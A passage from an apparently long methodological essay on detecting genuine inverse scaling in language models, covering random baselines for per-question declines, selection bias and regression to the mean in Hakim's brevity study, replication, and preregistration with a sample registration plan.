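4. For every question, subtract the second group's accuracy from the first group's. The two groups have the same composition, so any difference between them is luck.
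5. Find the share of questions on which this difference is at or below *t*. Call it D′(t).

The division into groups is arbitrary, so a researcher can repeat steps 3 to 5 with many divisions and average the results.

Call a question declining if its accuracy, averaged over all possible seeds, is lower at the larger size. The theorem states that if the runs are independent, then for any threshold chosen in advance,

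share of declining questions ≥ expected value of D(t) − D′(t).

It is enough to prove this for one question at a time. A declining question adds one to the count on the left and at most one on the right, because its contribution there is a difference between two probabilities. A question that isn't declining adds nothing on the left, so the proof requires its contribution on the right to be zero or negative. This means a large fall must be at least as likely in the baseline as in the real comparison.

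The real comparison subtracts ten small models from ten large ones. Exchanging five models from each side turns it into the baseline. If large models are at least as likely to get the question right, this exchange can only weaken the first group and strengthen the second, which makes a large fall more likely. If the two sizes are equally good, the exchange changes nothing and the two probabilities are equal. (The last line of the published proof states this ordering backwards, but the theorem is correct.)

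The subtraction often underestimates the share of declining questions, because questions on which larger models improve make D′(t) too high. Suppose small models have a 60 percent chance of answering a question correctly and large ones have a 90 percent chance. With ten runs of each, the chance that accuracy falls by at least 40 points is about 0.02 percent in the real comparison and 2.5 percent in the baseline.

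### At least 4 percent of questions

The table compares the smallest BERT with the largest on MNLI.

| Fall in accuracy | Share of questions | Expected by chance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 points or more | 4.22% | 0.35% | 3.87% |
| 90 points or more | 0.91% | Under 0.0001% | 0.91% |
| 100 points | 0.48% | Under 0.0001% | 0.48% |

So at least about 4 percent of the questions truly decline, although total accuracy rises by about 10 points. Based on the baseline, chance accounts for at most about 8 percent (0.35 out of 4.22) of the questions that fell by 40 points or more, and practically none of those that fell by 90 points or more.

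These figures treat each pretraining seed as one run because fine-tuning runs that share a pretrained model are not independent. Zhong and colleagues merged the five runs from each seed into a single set of answers. Using all 50 runs separately gave a higher estimate of 6 percent, but the theorem does not cover that case.

Zhong and colleagues give an example of how the baseline could fail. Suppose that one pretraining seed in ten produces small models that always get a certain question right, and the other nine produce small models that always get it wrong. Every large model has a 20 percent chance of getting it right, so large models are better on average, at 20 percent against 10. But if a study has two pretraining seeds per size and many fine-tuning runs of each, there is a 1 percent chance that both small seeds produce models that always get the question right, and accuracy will then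 appear to fall by 80 points with size. The baseline puts one small seed in each group, so it never shows a fall of more than 50 points and can't correct for this false decline. Zhong and colleagues think such extreme cases are unlikely in practice.

After seeing the results, they also chose the threshold that gave the highest bound. They estimate by bootstrap that this inflated the bound for the smallest and largest models by about 10 percent, so 3.9 percent should be closer to 3.5 percent. For BERT-base and BERT-large, the inflation was about 15 percent, which would lower a bound of 1.2 percent to about 1 percent.

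### Fewer seeds than a test of each question

A more familiar approach is to run Fisher's exact test on each question and apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to the p-values. Zhong and colleagues also tried this, using the false discovery rate that gave the approach its best result. The table gives each method's lower bound on the share of MNLI questions on which larger models do worse.

| Pretraining seeds per size | Smallest and largest: random baseline | Smallest and largest: Benjamini-Hochberg | Base and large: random baseline | Base and large: Benjamini-Hochberg |
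|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 6 | 3.1% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0% |
| 10 | 4.0% | 1.9% | 1.2% | 0% |

With two runs per size, Fisher's test can't give a p-value below 1/6, even if both small models are right and both large ones are wrong, so no single question can be significant. The random baseline avoids this problem by using the frequency of large falls in accuracy across the whole test. On most questions the runs all succeed or all fail, so chance rarely produces a large fall, and even a modest number of them is informative.

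Two seeds are enough to show that larger models do worse on some questions, but identifying any one of those questions with much confidence takes many runs.

Most of the noise on single questions came from fine-tuning, which takes little compute to repeat. On MNLI, fine-tuning contributed about twice as much variance as pretraining in the smallest models and six times as much in the largest. Repeating only the fine-tuning would remove most of the noise, but it would not provide the independent pretraining seeds that the theorem requires.

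### Wrong labels and consistent trends

If the official answer to a question is wrong, a better model will score worse on it. To see whether this explained the declines, the study's first author checked the official answers to 100 questions per task. About half were questions on which accuracy had fallen by at least 90 points and half came from the rest of the test, and the author did not know which were which.

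| Task | Label judged correct: declining questions | Label judged correct: other questions |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 66% | 86% |
| SST-2 | 55% | 88% |
| QQP | 60% | 87% |

Bad labels are more common among the declining questions, but most of the labels are correct. On MNLI, 0.91 percent of questions show a fall of at least 90 points, and 66 percent of those are correctly labelled. That is about 0.6 percent of all questions, far more than chance would produce. With only about 50 declining questions per task, the 66 percent has a margin of error of about 13 points. A second author repeated the check and got similar results. Neither author found a pattern that explained why large models fail on the correctly labelled questions.

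Accuracy on a question also tended to keep rising or keep falling as models grew. Zhong and colleagues grouped MNLI questions by their accuracy at the medium size, then compared the change from the smallest to the medium size with the change from the medium to the largest. The two changes were positively correlated in every group, with correlations between 0.03 and 0.33. Without this grouping they had found no correlation, but a question that medium models always get right has no room to improve, which hides any such trend. The relationship is weak, but one would expect it if some of the declines depend on size itself.

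### What later work has used

Later studies have mostly cited this work for the problem, not the method. *All Roads Lead to Rome?* (2023) repeats the 8 percent figure. Sellam and colleagues cite the work on the difficulty of drawing general conclusions from one released model, but their Multi-Bootstrap deals with average scores. *On the Limits of Scale* compares models question by question. Its 375 cases include 4,342 different questions that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong, but it has only one trained model per size.

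In *Deconstructing Distributions*, Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) plotted how often models classify each individual image correctly against the models' overall accuracy, which rises during training. On some images, models did worse as overall accuracy rose.

They then built a test set of such images by training several ResNet-18 models, a common type of image classifier, and picking the 100 images with the largest falls in each of ten categories. To avoid wrong labels, they considered only images that a stronger model had classified correctly. As overall accuracy rose from 60 to 80 percent, accuracy on the chosen images fell by about 20 points.

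Choosing images because ResNet-18's performance on them fell guarantees that the ResNet-18 runs used for the selection will show some decline. But the same decline appeared in DenseNet-121, a different type of classifier that wasn't used to choose the images, so luck in the ResNet-18 runs can't explain it. Versions of both classifiers pretrained on another image collection improved on the chosen images, so the decline depends on how the models learn.

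### Testing on the answers used for selection

Hakim's 2026 paper, *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, has no such check. Hakim gave 1,485 problems from five benchmarks to 31 models with 0.5 to 405 billion weights. A problem counted as inverse scaling if small models (up to 10 billion weights) beat large ones (at least 70 billion) by more than 5 points on average, and 115 problems did. Hakim then used the same answers to compare the small and large models on those 115 problems, and reported an average gap of 28.4 points with p-values below 0.001.

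Each of the 115 problems is in the set because small models did better on it, so a test like this would find a significant difference even if model size had no effect on any problem.

If 10 small and 5 large models all have a 70 percent chance of getting each question right, with independent answers, the small models will still lead by 20 points or more on 27 percent of the questions. On those questions, the small models will average about 79 percent and the large models about 48, a gap of about 32 points. With Hakim's threshold of 5 points, 41 percent of the questions would qualify, with an average gap of about 24 points.

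Only 7.7 percent of Hakim's problems qualified, partly because large models are better on many of them and partly because, on some, nearly all models were right or nearly all were wrong. The example therefore doesn't prove that the 115 problems are due to chance, but it shows that chance can produce a gap as large as the one reported.

The paper counts 11 large models, but only four of the models it lists have at least 70 billion weights. With four models, a single mistake lowers the large models' average on a problem by 25 points. All four are also versions of Llama, while the small models come from many developers, so Llama models in particular may do badly on some of the problems.

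Hakim supports the result with further checks, but they don't address how the problems were selected. The pattern appears in four model families and on all five benchmarks, and accuracy on the 115 problems falls steadily as model size increases, but these analyses all use problems chosen because they showed the pattern. The tests for memorised answers address a different explanation for the result.

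The researcher could estimate how many of the 115 problems to expect by chance using a random baseline that compares mixed groups of small and large models, as Zhong and colleagues did. The estimate would be rougher than theirs because it would treat the models of each size as independent draws, even though four versions of Llama are not independent.

### Regression to the mean

A score chosen for being unusually low is typically low partly because of bad luck. That luck doesn't carry over to a second measurement, so the second score is higher on average even if nothing has changed, an effect called regression to the mean.

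In the example above, the large models scored 48 percent on the selected questions, although their true accuracy was 70 percent. If they answered those questions again with independent noise, they would average 70 percent, a gain of 22 points. The small models would fall from 79 to 70. Anyone who had changed the prompt in the meantime might mistakenly conclude that the new prompt had closed the gap.

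Hakim's main experiment resembles this. Seven models answered the 115 problems again, with instructions to keep their answers short (for school mathematics, under 50 words). The four large models' accuracy rose from 40.2 to 66.5 percent, while the three small models' accuracy fell from 84.4 to 81.3 percent. Regression to the mean would shift both figures in these directions.

Regression to the mean may have contributed to the difference between Hakim's control and short-answer scores. The control used the same prompts as the selection, and the models always picked the most probable next token. Rerunning a model this way reproduces nearly all of its answers, so the bad luck that helped a problem qualify would have stayed in the control score. The short-answer prompt changed the wording, and even a neutral rewording can turn some wrong answers into right ones. A control that used fresh random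 answers to the original prompt would have made the comparison fairer, because its score would already have moved back towards the mean.

Hakim also chose the large models partly because long answers seemed to hurt them most. These models trailed the small ones by 44.2 points in the control, compared with 28.4 in the full analysis. Because this choice was a second selection on the same scores, Hakim calls the reported two-thirds reduction in the gap an upper bound.

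On the mathematics and science problems, the large models moved ahead of the small ones by 7.7 to 15.9 points when they answered briefly. Hakim takes this as proof of hidden ability, but regression to the mean could also produce it. Large models led by about 10 points on the problems that the paper classes as normal, so they would be expected to regain roughly that lead on any problem that was among the 115 only through bad luck.

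In *On the Limits of Scale*, larger models recovered 43.5 percent of their lost questions by reasoning step by step, but some of those answers would probably have changed under any new prompt.

### What the short answers still show

Regression to the mean is unlikely to explain the whole gain. A model usually answers two wordings of a problem similarly, so some of the chance error under the first prompt carries over to the new one. The small models also lost only about 3 points, compared with 9 in the example.

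The experiment also shows that the large models can get about two-thirds of these problems right, including some lucky guesses, so their low scores with the original prompt don't simply reflect a lack of ability. The instruction shortened the large models' typical answer from 197 tokens to 78, as intended.

Hakim also tested a third prompt that asked for only the answer. The large models scored 61.7 percent with it, about 5 points lower than with the prompt for short answers. Neither prompt was used to choose the problems, so regression to the mean should affect both scores about equally and largely cancel out in the comparison. The difference suggests that a little reasoning helps. It doesn't show how much harm long reasoning does, because that requires a comparison with the original prompt.

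Stronger evidence may already exist. By the paper's stated size limits, Llama 3.1 405B is the only one of the four large models that was used to select the problems. Two of the others have fewer than 70 billion weights, and the third is not among the 31 models listed. Llama 3.1 405B gained 25.7 points, so if the overall figure is a simple average, the other three averaged about 26.5. It would be hard to attribute so large a gain to the selection if those three models weren't used in it. But the paper elsewhere describes one of them, a DeepSeek model with 67 billion weights, as large, and its count of 11 large models doesn't fit the stated limits, so some of the three may also have been used.

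### Splitting the models

A clear separation between the models that select the problems and the models that test them would remove this doubt:

1. Divide the models at random into a selection half and a test half, each with small and large models. Keep models from the same family together, since they tend to make the same mistakes.
2. Use only the selection half to find problems on which small models do better.
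3. Measure the gap between small and large models on those problems in the test half.
4. Give the test half both the original prompt and the short-answer prompt, and compare the scores.
5. Swap the halves, repeat, and average the results.

If size made no difference, as in the example with 15 models, the gap in the test half would average zero, however large it was in the selection half. If the declines are real, a gap will remain, though usually a smaller one. The bad luck that got problems selected also wouldn't affect the test half's scores with the original prompt, so regression to the mean could no longer explain a gain from short answers. Adding a prompt that rewords the problem without limiting the answer's length would then show whether brevity itself causes the gain.

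Steps 2 and 3 can reuse existing answers if each half has enough models. Hakim's list doesn't have enough, because the four models that count as large all belong to the Llama family and would have to stay in the same half. A proper split would need large models from other developers, which would also show whether the 115 problems are hard for large models in general or only for Llama models.

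## Confirming a reversal on new data and registering the analysis in advance

Corrections for multiple comparisons only work if readers know how many comparisons the researcher made. If a paper reports that larger models did worse on one task, with a p-value of 0.01, but leaves out 49 other tests, readers can't make the right correction.

Sometimes a researcher runs only one test but chooses it after seeing the data, so there are no extra tests to count. For example, they might notice that a large model often picks the wrong letter on multiple-choice questions, and then decide to score answers by letter. Different data would have led them to a different test.

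### Choices that leave no trace

Maziarz, in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, describes a simulation of psychology experiments by Simmons and colleagues. Five flexible choices, such as switching between two outcome measures or adding more observations, raised the rate of false positives from 5 percent to over 60 percent. A reversal study involves at least six choices of this kind:

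| Choice | How it can produce an apparent reversal | What to fix in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Reporting the tasks with declines and omitting the rest | The full list of tasks |
| Prompts | Trying new wordings until the large model does badly | The exact text of every prompt |
| Metric | Picking a metric after seeing the results on several | One main metric |
| Checkpoint | Comparing a lucky small checkpoint with an unlucky large one | The training step, or the steps to average |
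| Model families | Leaving out families in which scores rise | Every family and size |
| Stopping point | Adding runs or questions until the fall is significant | The number of runs and questions |

Ten tasks, four prompts, three metrics, five checkpoints and four families already allow 2,400 combinations. Choosing when to stop collecting data adds to the problem. A researcher who tests for a difference after each of five equal batches of data and stops at the first p-value below 0.05 has about a 14 percent chance of a false positive.

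*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists about 30 such choices, including some that benchmark studies rarely mention, such as how to treat refusals. If a model refuses 10 percent of the questions and gets 80 percent of the others right, it scores 72 percent when refusals count as errors and 80 percent when the researcher drops them. A large model that refuses more often than a small one could therefore show a reversal under one rule but not the other.

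### What counts as new data

Researchers can solve this problem by repeating the analysis unchanged on data that had no influence on it, even if nobody recorded the earlier attempts. Suppose someone screens 200 tasks on which model size makes no difference and keeps the ten or so with a p-value below 0.05. Retesting those tasks on independent data at the same threshold would leave about 0.5 false findings on average. Dividing the threshold by ten would keep the chance of any false finding at or below 5 percent.

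Published claims often fail when tested on new data. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* reports new tests of 274 positive claims, of which 151 (55 percent) held up. Small samples are unlikely to explain the failures, because the typical replication had a 99.6 percent chance of detecting an effect of the original size. Regression to the mean may explain some of them, so a second study of a reversal should be large enough to detect the smallest fall that matters, even if the first study found a larger one.

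Different kinds of new data rule out different explanations. The table starts with the weakest.

| New data | What it rules out | What could still explain the fall |
|---|---|---|
| New answers from the same models to the same questions | Luck in the answers | The choice of questions, or an unlucky training run |
| New questions for the same models | Luck in the questions as well | An unlucky training run |
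| New questions and new training seeds | Unlucky runs as well | Something peculiar to the training text or method |
| New questions and new model families | Peculiarities of one family as well | A flaw in the task, or text that all the families share |

New questions are enough to confirm a reversal between two particular models, but for a claim about model size, new training seeds matter more. Testing new seeds on the old questions rules out an unlucky training run, but the fall in score might still be limited to those questions.

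The strongest confirmation is seeing the fall again in a new model family. If it doesn't reappear, the result is ambiguous, because the first fall may have been real but specific to one developer's training data. Researchers should therefore try new seeds in the original family first if they have the resources to train them. A family released after the questions were final can't have influenced the choice of questions, but its developers may have trained on the questions if those were public.

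New data can also reproduce a mistake. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* (Devezer, Navarro and colleagues, 2021) simulated a regression that ignores measurement error. In one example, the true effect was 20, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 7.9 to 12.4. More data of the same kind would keep giving the same wrong answer. Likewise, a test on which the right answer is always "Yes" would show a decline in every model family whose larger models tend to answer "No" more often.

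### Publishing the plan first

Preregistration means publishing the hypothesis, the data to be collected and the planned analysis before seeing the results, usually on a website that records the date. It separates confirmatory research, which tests a prediction on data not used to make it, from exploratory research, which looks for patterns worth testing.

Vaccaro argues that experiments on AI systems need preregistration because researchers have many free choices and each attempt costs very little. To illustrate this, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, in which a number seen earlier pulls a later estimate towards it. The simulation crossed nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, giving 2,430 specifications. On the anchoring index, zero means no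 effect, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The results ranged from negative values, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to values above 1.

A researcher could therefore have reported human-like anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse, each with a reasonable-looking method. They could also have picked three models that agreed and presented them as a robustness check. But the range of results shows little about how often each one occurs, and it tends to widen as more specifications are tried. Some of the variation is informative, such as differences between models in how much an anchor affects them. A result that depends on the outlier rule, however, is a reason to be cautious about the analysis.

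Vaccaro's proposed template asks for:

- the exact model versions, settings and prompts, word for word
- the number of prompts and models tried in pilot work, and whether the results shaped the hypothesis
- the main outcome, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting it
- the treatment of refused or malformed answers
- every variation planned as a robustness check, with a promise to report them all
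- a statement that data collection has not begun

A plan may also include conditional steps, such as using harder questions if pilot accuracy exceeds 90 percent, as long as the rules for them are written before the pilot.

### The evidence from psychology

The most striking evidence comes from registered reports, in which a journal reviews a study's plan and agrees to publish the study whatever the result. Over 300 journals offer this format, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) looked at the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary papers in psychology. The results supported it in 44 percent of the registered reports and 96 percent of the ordinary papers.

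Parapsychology offers a check on reporting practices because, if extrasensory perception does not exist, about 5 percent of honest tests should be significant at the 0.05 level. *Registered reports*, a study of early experiments in that field, found that 8.4 percent of 131 tests in registered reports were significant (95 percent confidence interval 4.0 to 16.8), compared with 28.4 percent of 232 tests in other papers (21.5 to 36.4).

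However, registered reports both fix the analysis in advance and remove the incentive to publish only successes. Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, isolated the first effect by comparing 193 preregistered psychology studies that had no advance acceptance with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. The share of positive results was almost the same, at 69 and 68 percent. Vaccaro cites this study as evidence that preregistration leads to more null results, but the study found no such effect.

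The comparison could have missed a difference because van den Akker and colleagues counted the hypotheses in the plan for studies that had one, but nearly every result in the results section for the others. Including minor results probably lowered the share of positive ones in studies without a plan. Researchers with a plan were more likely to have calculated the sample size they needed (55 against 23 percent), and their typical sample was almost twice as large. Researchers who choose to preregister may also be more careful in general, so the plan itself may not explain all of these differences.

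The evidence is therefore stronger for registered reports than for preregistration alone. How detailed the plan is may matter too. According to Maziarz, a study of economics experiments by Brodeur and colleagues concluded that plans can reduce selective analysis if they are detailed enough.

### Held-out tests and cheap experiments

Machine-learning researchers already set aside test data, develop a model without it, and use the data once at the end, a safeguard that psychologists mostly lack. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, explain why this isn't always enough. Test data can leak into training, researchers may reuse it after a disappointing score, and they can still choose the problem itself to get a good result.

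In one example, researchers tried to predict how widely posts would spread on social media. Their predictions of whether a post would get at least ten reposts were close to 100 percent accurate, because very few posts get that many. Their predictions of the number of reposts explained only about 35 percent of the variation. A held-out test would have confirmed both figures. Similarly, researchers who use held-out questions in a reversal study can still choose the metric or the model families after seeing the scores.

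Hofman and colleagues propose registering in two phases. Before training, researchers record the question, the data, the metrics and the baselines. After training but before the final test, they record the details of the model and any changes to the plan. Six doctoral students tried this while predicting depression from a survey of teenagers. Five saw clear value in it. But when asked what they would do if the test score were lower than expected, three of the six described steps that involved going back to the test data. The group was small and the question hypothetical, but the answers suggest that people won't learn from a form alone why the test data should be used only once.

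The two phases suit reversal studies well, because researchers can record which failed runs they exclude before they see any task scores.

Vaccaro also answers an objection from Horton and colleagues, who see little benefit in registering an experiment that costs "$1 and 30 seconds". Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes it easy to keep trying until something works. Researchers who combine the results of existing studies can also repeat their analyses almost for free, and registering such reviews is now widely accepted. In reversal studies, testing a released model costs so little that researchers can keep searching for a reversal, but training ten new models is expensive enough to discourage repeated attempts.

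### Exploration and early looks

*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) presents the arguments for and against preregistration as a dialogue between two invented philosophers. The sceptic cites a study which found that multilingual BERT, a model trained on many languages, transfers knowledge best between languages with similar structures, and argues that nobody could have listed all the interesting comparisons beforehand. The other philosopher answers that such work is exploratory and needn't be registered. The sceptic then worries that registered studies will gain prestige, so supervisors will steer students away from exploration.

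There is some evidence that registration doesn't make published research duller. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports as more rigorous and saw no difference in novelty or creativity. Because the study covered only published papers, it can't show whether registration deterred researchers from pursuing some ideas. Exploration also produced most of the reversals in this field, so a rule that discouraged it would leave fewer reversals to confirm.

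A harder problem is that anyone can download a public model, find a decline, and register it as a "prediction" the same afternoon. The remedy proposed in the dialogue is to register before collecting data. The sceptic objects that this would allow only one registered study per dataset, and that few papers on language models introduce a new dataset. The reply is that the field should be producing more new test sets anyway.

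Reversal studies can also get new data from an old test by training new models. Or a researcher can register a prediction about models that nobody has released yet. In both cases, readers can compare the date of the plan with the date of the models. For existing models, readers have to rely on the researcher's honesty about earlier tests. Researchers who use Vaccaro's template are asked to report this history. They can lie, but making a false statement on a dated public record is riskier than not mentioning the earlier tests.

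### Departures from the plan and weak theories

Maziarz reviews evidence that plans are often vague and that researchers often depart from them without saying so, including an assessment of plans from 300 psychology papers. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, objects that evaluators in this kind of assessment were told to ignore details that a plan gave by reference to another paper, although real readers would look them up. Some departures improve a study, for example when the planned test turns out to rest on a false assumption. Reporting the results of both the planned and the revised analysis lets readers judge whether the change mattered.

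In *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, Szollosi and colleagues (2020) argue that a statistical test is informative only if the statistical model matches the theory behind it, and that preregistering the analysis doesn't improve a poor match. In *Unpacking the Disagreement*, Donkin and Szollosi add that an explanation invented after the results can still be seriously tested if it has consequences beyond the data that inspired it. They say it shouldn't matter whether someone thought of a good argument before or after the experiment.

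This criticism applies to reversals. A team could have correctly predicted, in a registered analysis, that larger models would score lower on Modus Tollens without learning whether those models reason worse. An explanation proposed later can also be tested on old data. If larger models fail on Memo Trap because they know the phrases too well, they should fail most often on the most common phrases, and a team could check this using existing answers.

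But a good explanation doesn't correct a misleading p-value. *Preregistration is hard, and worthwhile*, an article in favour of the practice, makes the modest claim that a plan reduces flexibility that researchers don't notice they have. The two positions are compatible, because a plan helps show that scores fell by more than chance would explain, while the design of the task determines what the fall means.

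Maziarz argues that studies can conflict even when their registered plans are perfect. Journals reward surprising results, and results often depend on small details of design, so different teams may register different designs in the hope of contradicting earlier work. The field then ends up with careful studies that disagree. Agreeing on a shared set of designs and reporting the results from all of them would reduce this problem.

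### A retraction over preregistration claims

In September 2024, *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted a paper by Protzko and colleagues that had reported high replication rates for new findings in social science and credited rigorous practices, including preregistration. Its authors included the director of the Center for Open Science, which promotes preregistration. In *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, Bak-Coleman and Devezer had pointed out that the project did not start as a study of replication rates, and that Protzko and colleagues had not preregistered those analyses despite claiming to have done so.

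The retraction notice, quoted in Jessica Hullman's *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (2024), also cites the selection of outcomes and analyses "with knowledge of the data". Hullman, who reviewed the paper during the journal's investigation, searched for the plans of the pilot studies and found only a few. Two reviewers had complained before publication that details on the pilots were missing. Hullman afterward doubted that preregistration and similar practices make results solid.

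The case is a strong reason not to trust the word "preregistered" in a paper. But critics could prove the mismatch only because the project's plans and files were public. A registration protects readers if someone compares it with the paper, and journals could make that comparison part of peer review.

### The record in machine learning

Preregistration remains rare in machine learning. After a small trial in computer vision in 2019, NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, hosted preregistration workshops in 2020 and 2021. Authors submitted papers with a plan but no results, and reviewers judged the argument and the design. The organisers of the 2020 workshop complained in NeurIPS's *The pre-registration experiment* that the field rewards record scores and that researchers omit negative results, which other groups then waste time rediscovering. The computer science bibliography dblp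 lists the proceedings of both workshops and no later edition on its page *NIPS Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*.

Van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP research*, wrote preregistration questions for different kinds of language research and argued for registered reports. Two years later, Søgaard and colleagues saw no sign that the workshops had changed practice. *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI venues still don't require preregistration and argues that they should. There are small signs of interest. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed checklist for reporting AI evaluations, includes a question about whether the developers published their task-selection criteria before building the evaluation.

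The extra work may be one reason researchers have been slow to adopt preregistration. *A survey on how preregistration affects the research workflow* (Sarafoglou, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022) covered 355 researchers, 299 of whom had preregistered a study. Most believed preregistration improved their projects, but it also meant more work.

### Other ways to expose hidden choices

Releasing every model's answer to every question lets readers repeat the paired tests, try another metric and look for wrong labels. This takes little effort and should be routine. But, as Vaccaro says of open code, it makes the published analysis reproducible without revealing the analyses the researcher abandoned.

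A specification curve shows many paths at once:

1. List every reasonable option for each choice, such as four prompts, three metrics, two answer formats and two rules for invalid answers.
2. Run all 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 48 combinations.
3. Calculate the change in score from the small models to the large ones under each.
4. Plot the 48 results from lowest to highest, and mark which options produced each one.

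If 45 of the 48 combinations of analysis options show a fall, the result doesn't depend on one lucky choice. But the combinations aren't independent, because they all use the same models and questions. To calculate a p-value from five training runs at each of two sizes, a researcher can label five of the ten runs as small and five as large in all 252 possible ways, and count the falls each time. The p-value is the share of labelings with at least as many falls as the real one. The count still depends on which options the researcher included, so it is more convincing if they registered the list first.

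Outsiders can also run the test, as the Inverse Scaling Prize did with private models. Other researchers could send their questions and scoring code to a laboratory with unreleased models. The laboratory should agree beforehand to publish the result either way. For machine learning in health, *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health* (2019) suggests regularly releasing new data and changing the official test sets, on the grounds that ordinary preregistration fits model development poorly. Researchers studying reversals could likewise write new questions for each generation of models.

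### A sample registration

The registration below uses illustrative numbers. Suppose ten pilot runs had a standard deviation of 2 points between seeds. Because ten runs leave this figure uncertain, the plan assumes 3. It also assumes that the difference between the two sizes has a variance of 0.16 from question to question. With 12 runs per size and 3,000 questions per task, the standard error of the fall is

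√(2 × 0.03² / 12 + 0.16 / 3,000) = 0.014, or 1.4 points.

Because there are three tasks, each one gets a 98.3 percent confidence interval, which extends 2.59 standard errors, or 3.7 points, either side of the estimate. The design has about an 80 percent chance of detecting a true fall of 5 points on any one task. If the standard error turns out as planned, an estimated fall above 3.7 points will support the claim, one below 1.3 points will count against it, and anything in between will be inconclusive.

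| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Models with 1 billion weights follow instructions that conflict with familiar text less often than models with 100 million weights. |
| Earlier work | We tried six prompts and two metrics on ten public models. We will not reuse those models or questions. We have not yet trained the models for this study. |
| Models and seeds | We will train 12 models at each size on the same 100 billion tokens, without fine-tuning. Each will have its own seed for starting weights and data order. We will set the learning rate for each size by training loss, using separate runs. |
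| Tasks | (1) End a familiar phrase in an unfamiliar way. (2) Repeat a sentence without correcting its mistake. (3) Use a new meaning for a known symbol. Each task has 3,000 unpublished questions, and a control version without the conflict. |
| Prompt and metric | We attach one prompt per task. An answer is correct if the model gives it a higher probability than the familiar alternative. |
| Checkpoint | We will average each model's scores over its last five checkpoints. |
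| Smallest fall of interest | 5 percentage points in average accuracy. |
| Test | We will calculate a confidence interval for the fall on each task that includes the variation between both runs and questions. |
| Correction | Bonferroni over three tasks, which gives 98.3 percent intervals. |
| Support | The interval lies entirely above zero and includes or exceeds 5 points. We will make the general claim only if at least two tasks support it and none refutes it. |
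| Refutation | The interval lies entirely below 5 points, even if it excludes zero. The claim also fails on a task if the control version shows an equal or larger fall. |
| Inconclusive result | The interval includes both zero and 5 points. We will report this and will not add runs. |
| Exclusions | Before testing any task, we will list runs whose final training loss is more than 2 percent above the median for their size. We will report results with and without them. |
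| Next stage | If the claim succeeds, another team will run the same questions and code on a model family that we have not tested. |
| Publication | We will publish every run's score, every answer and every departure from this plan, whatever the result. |
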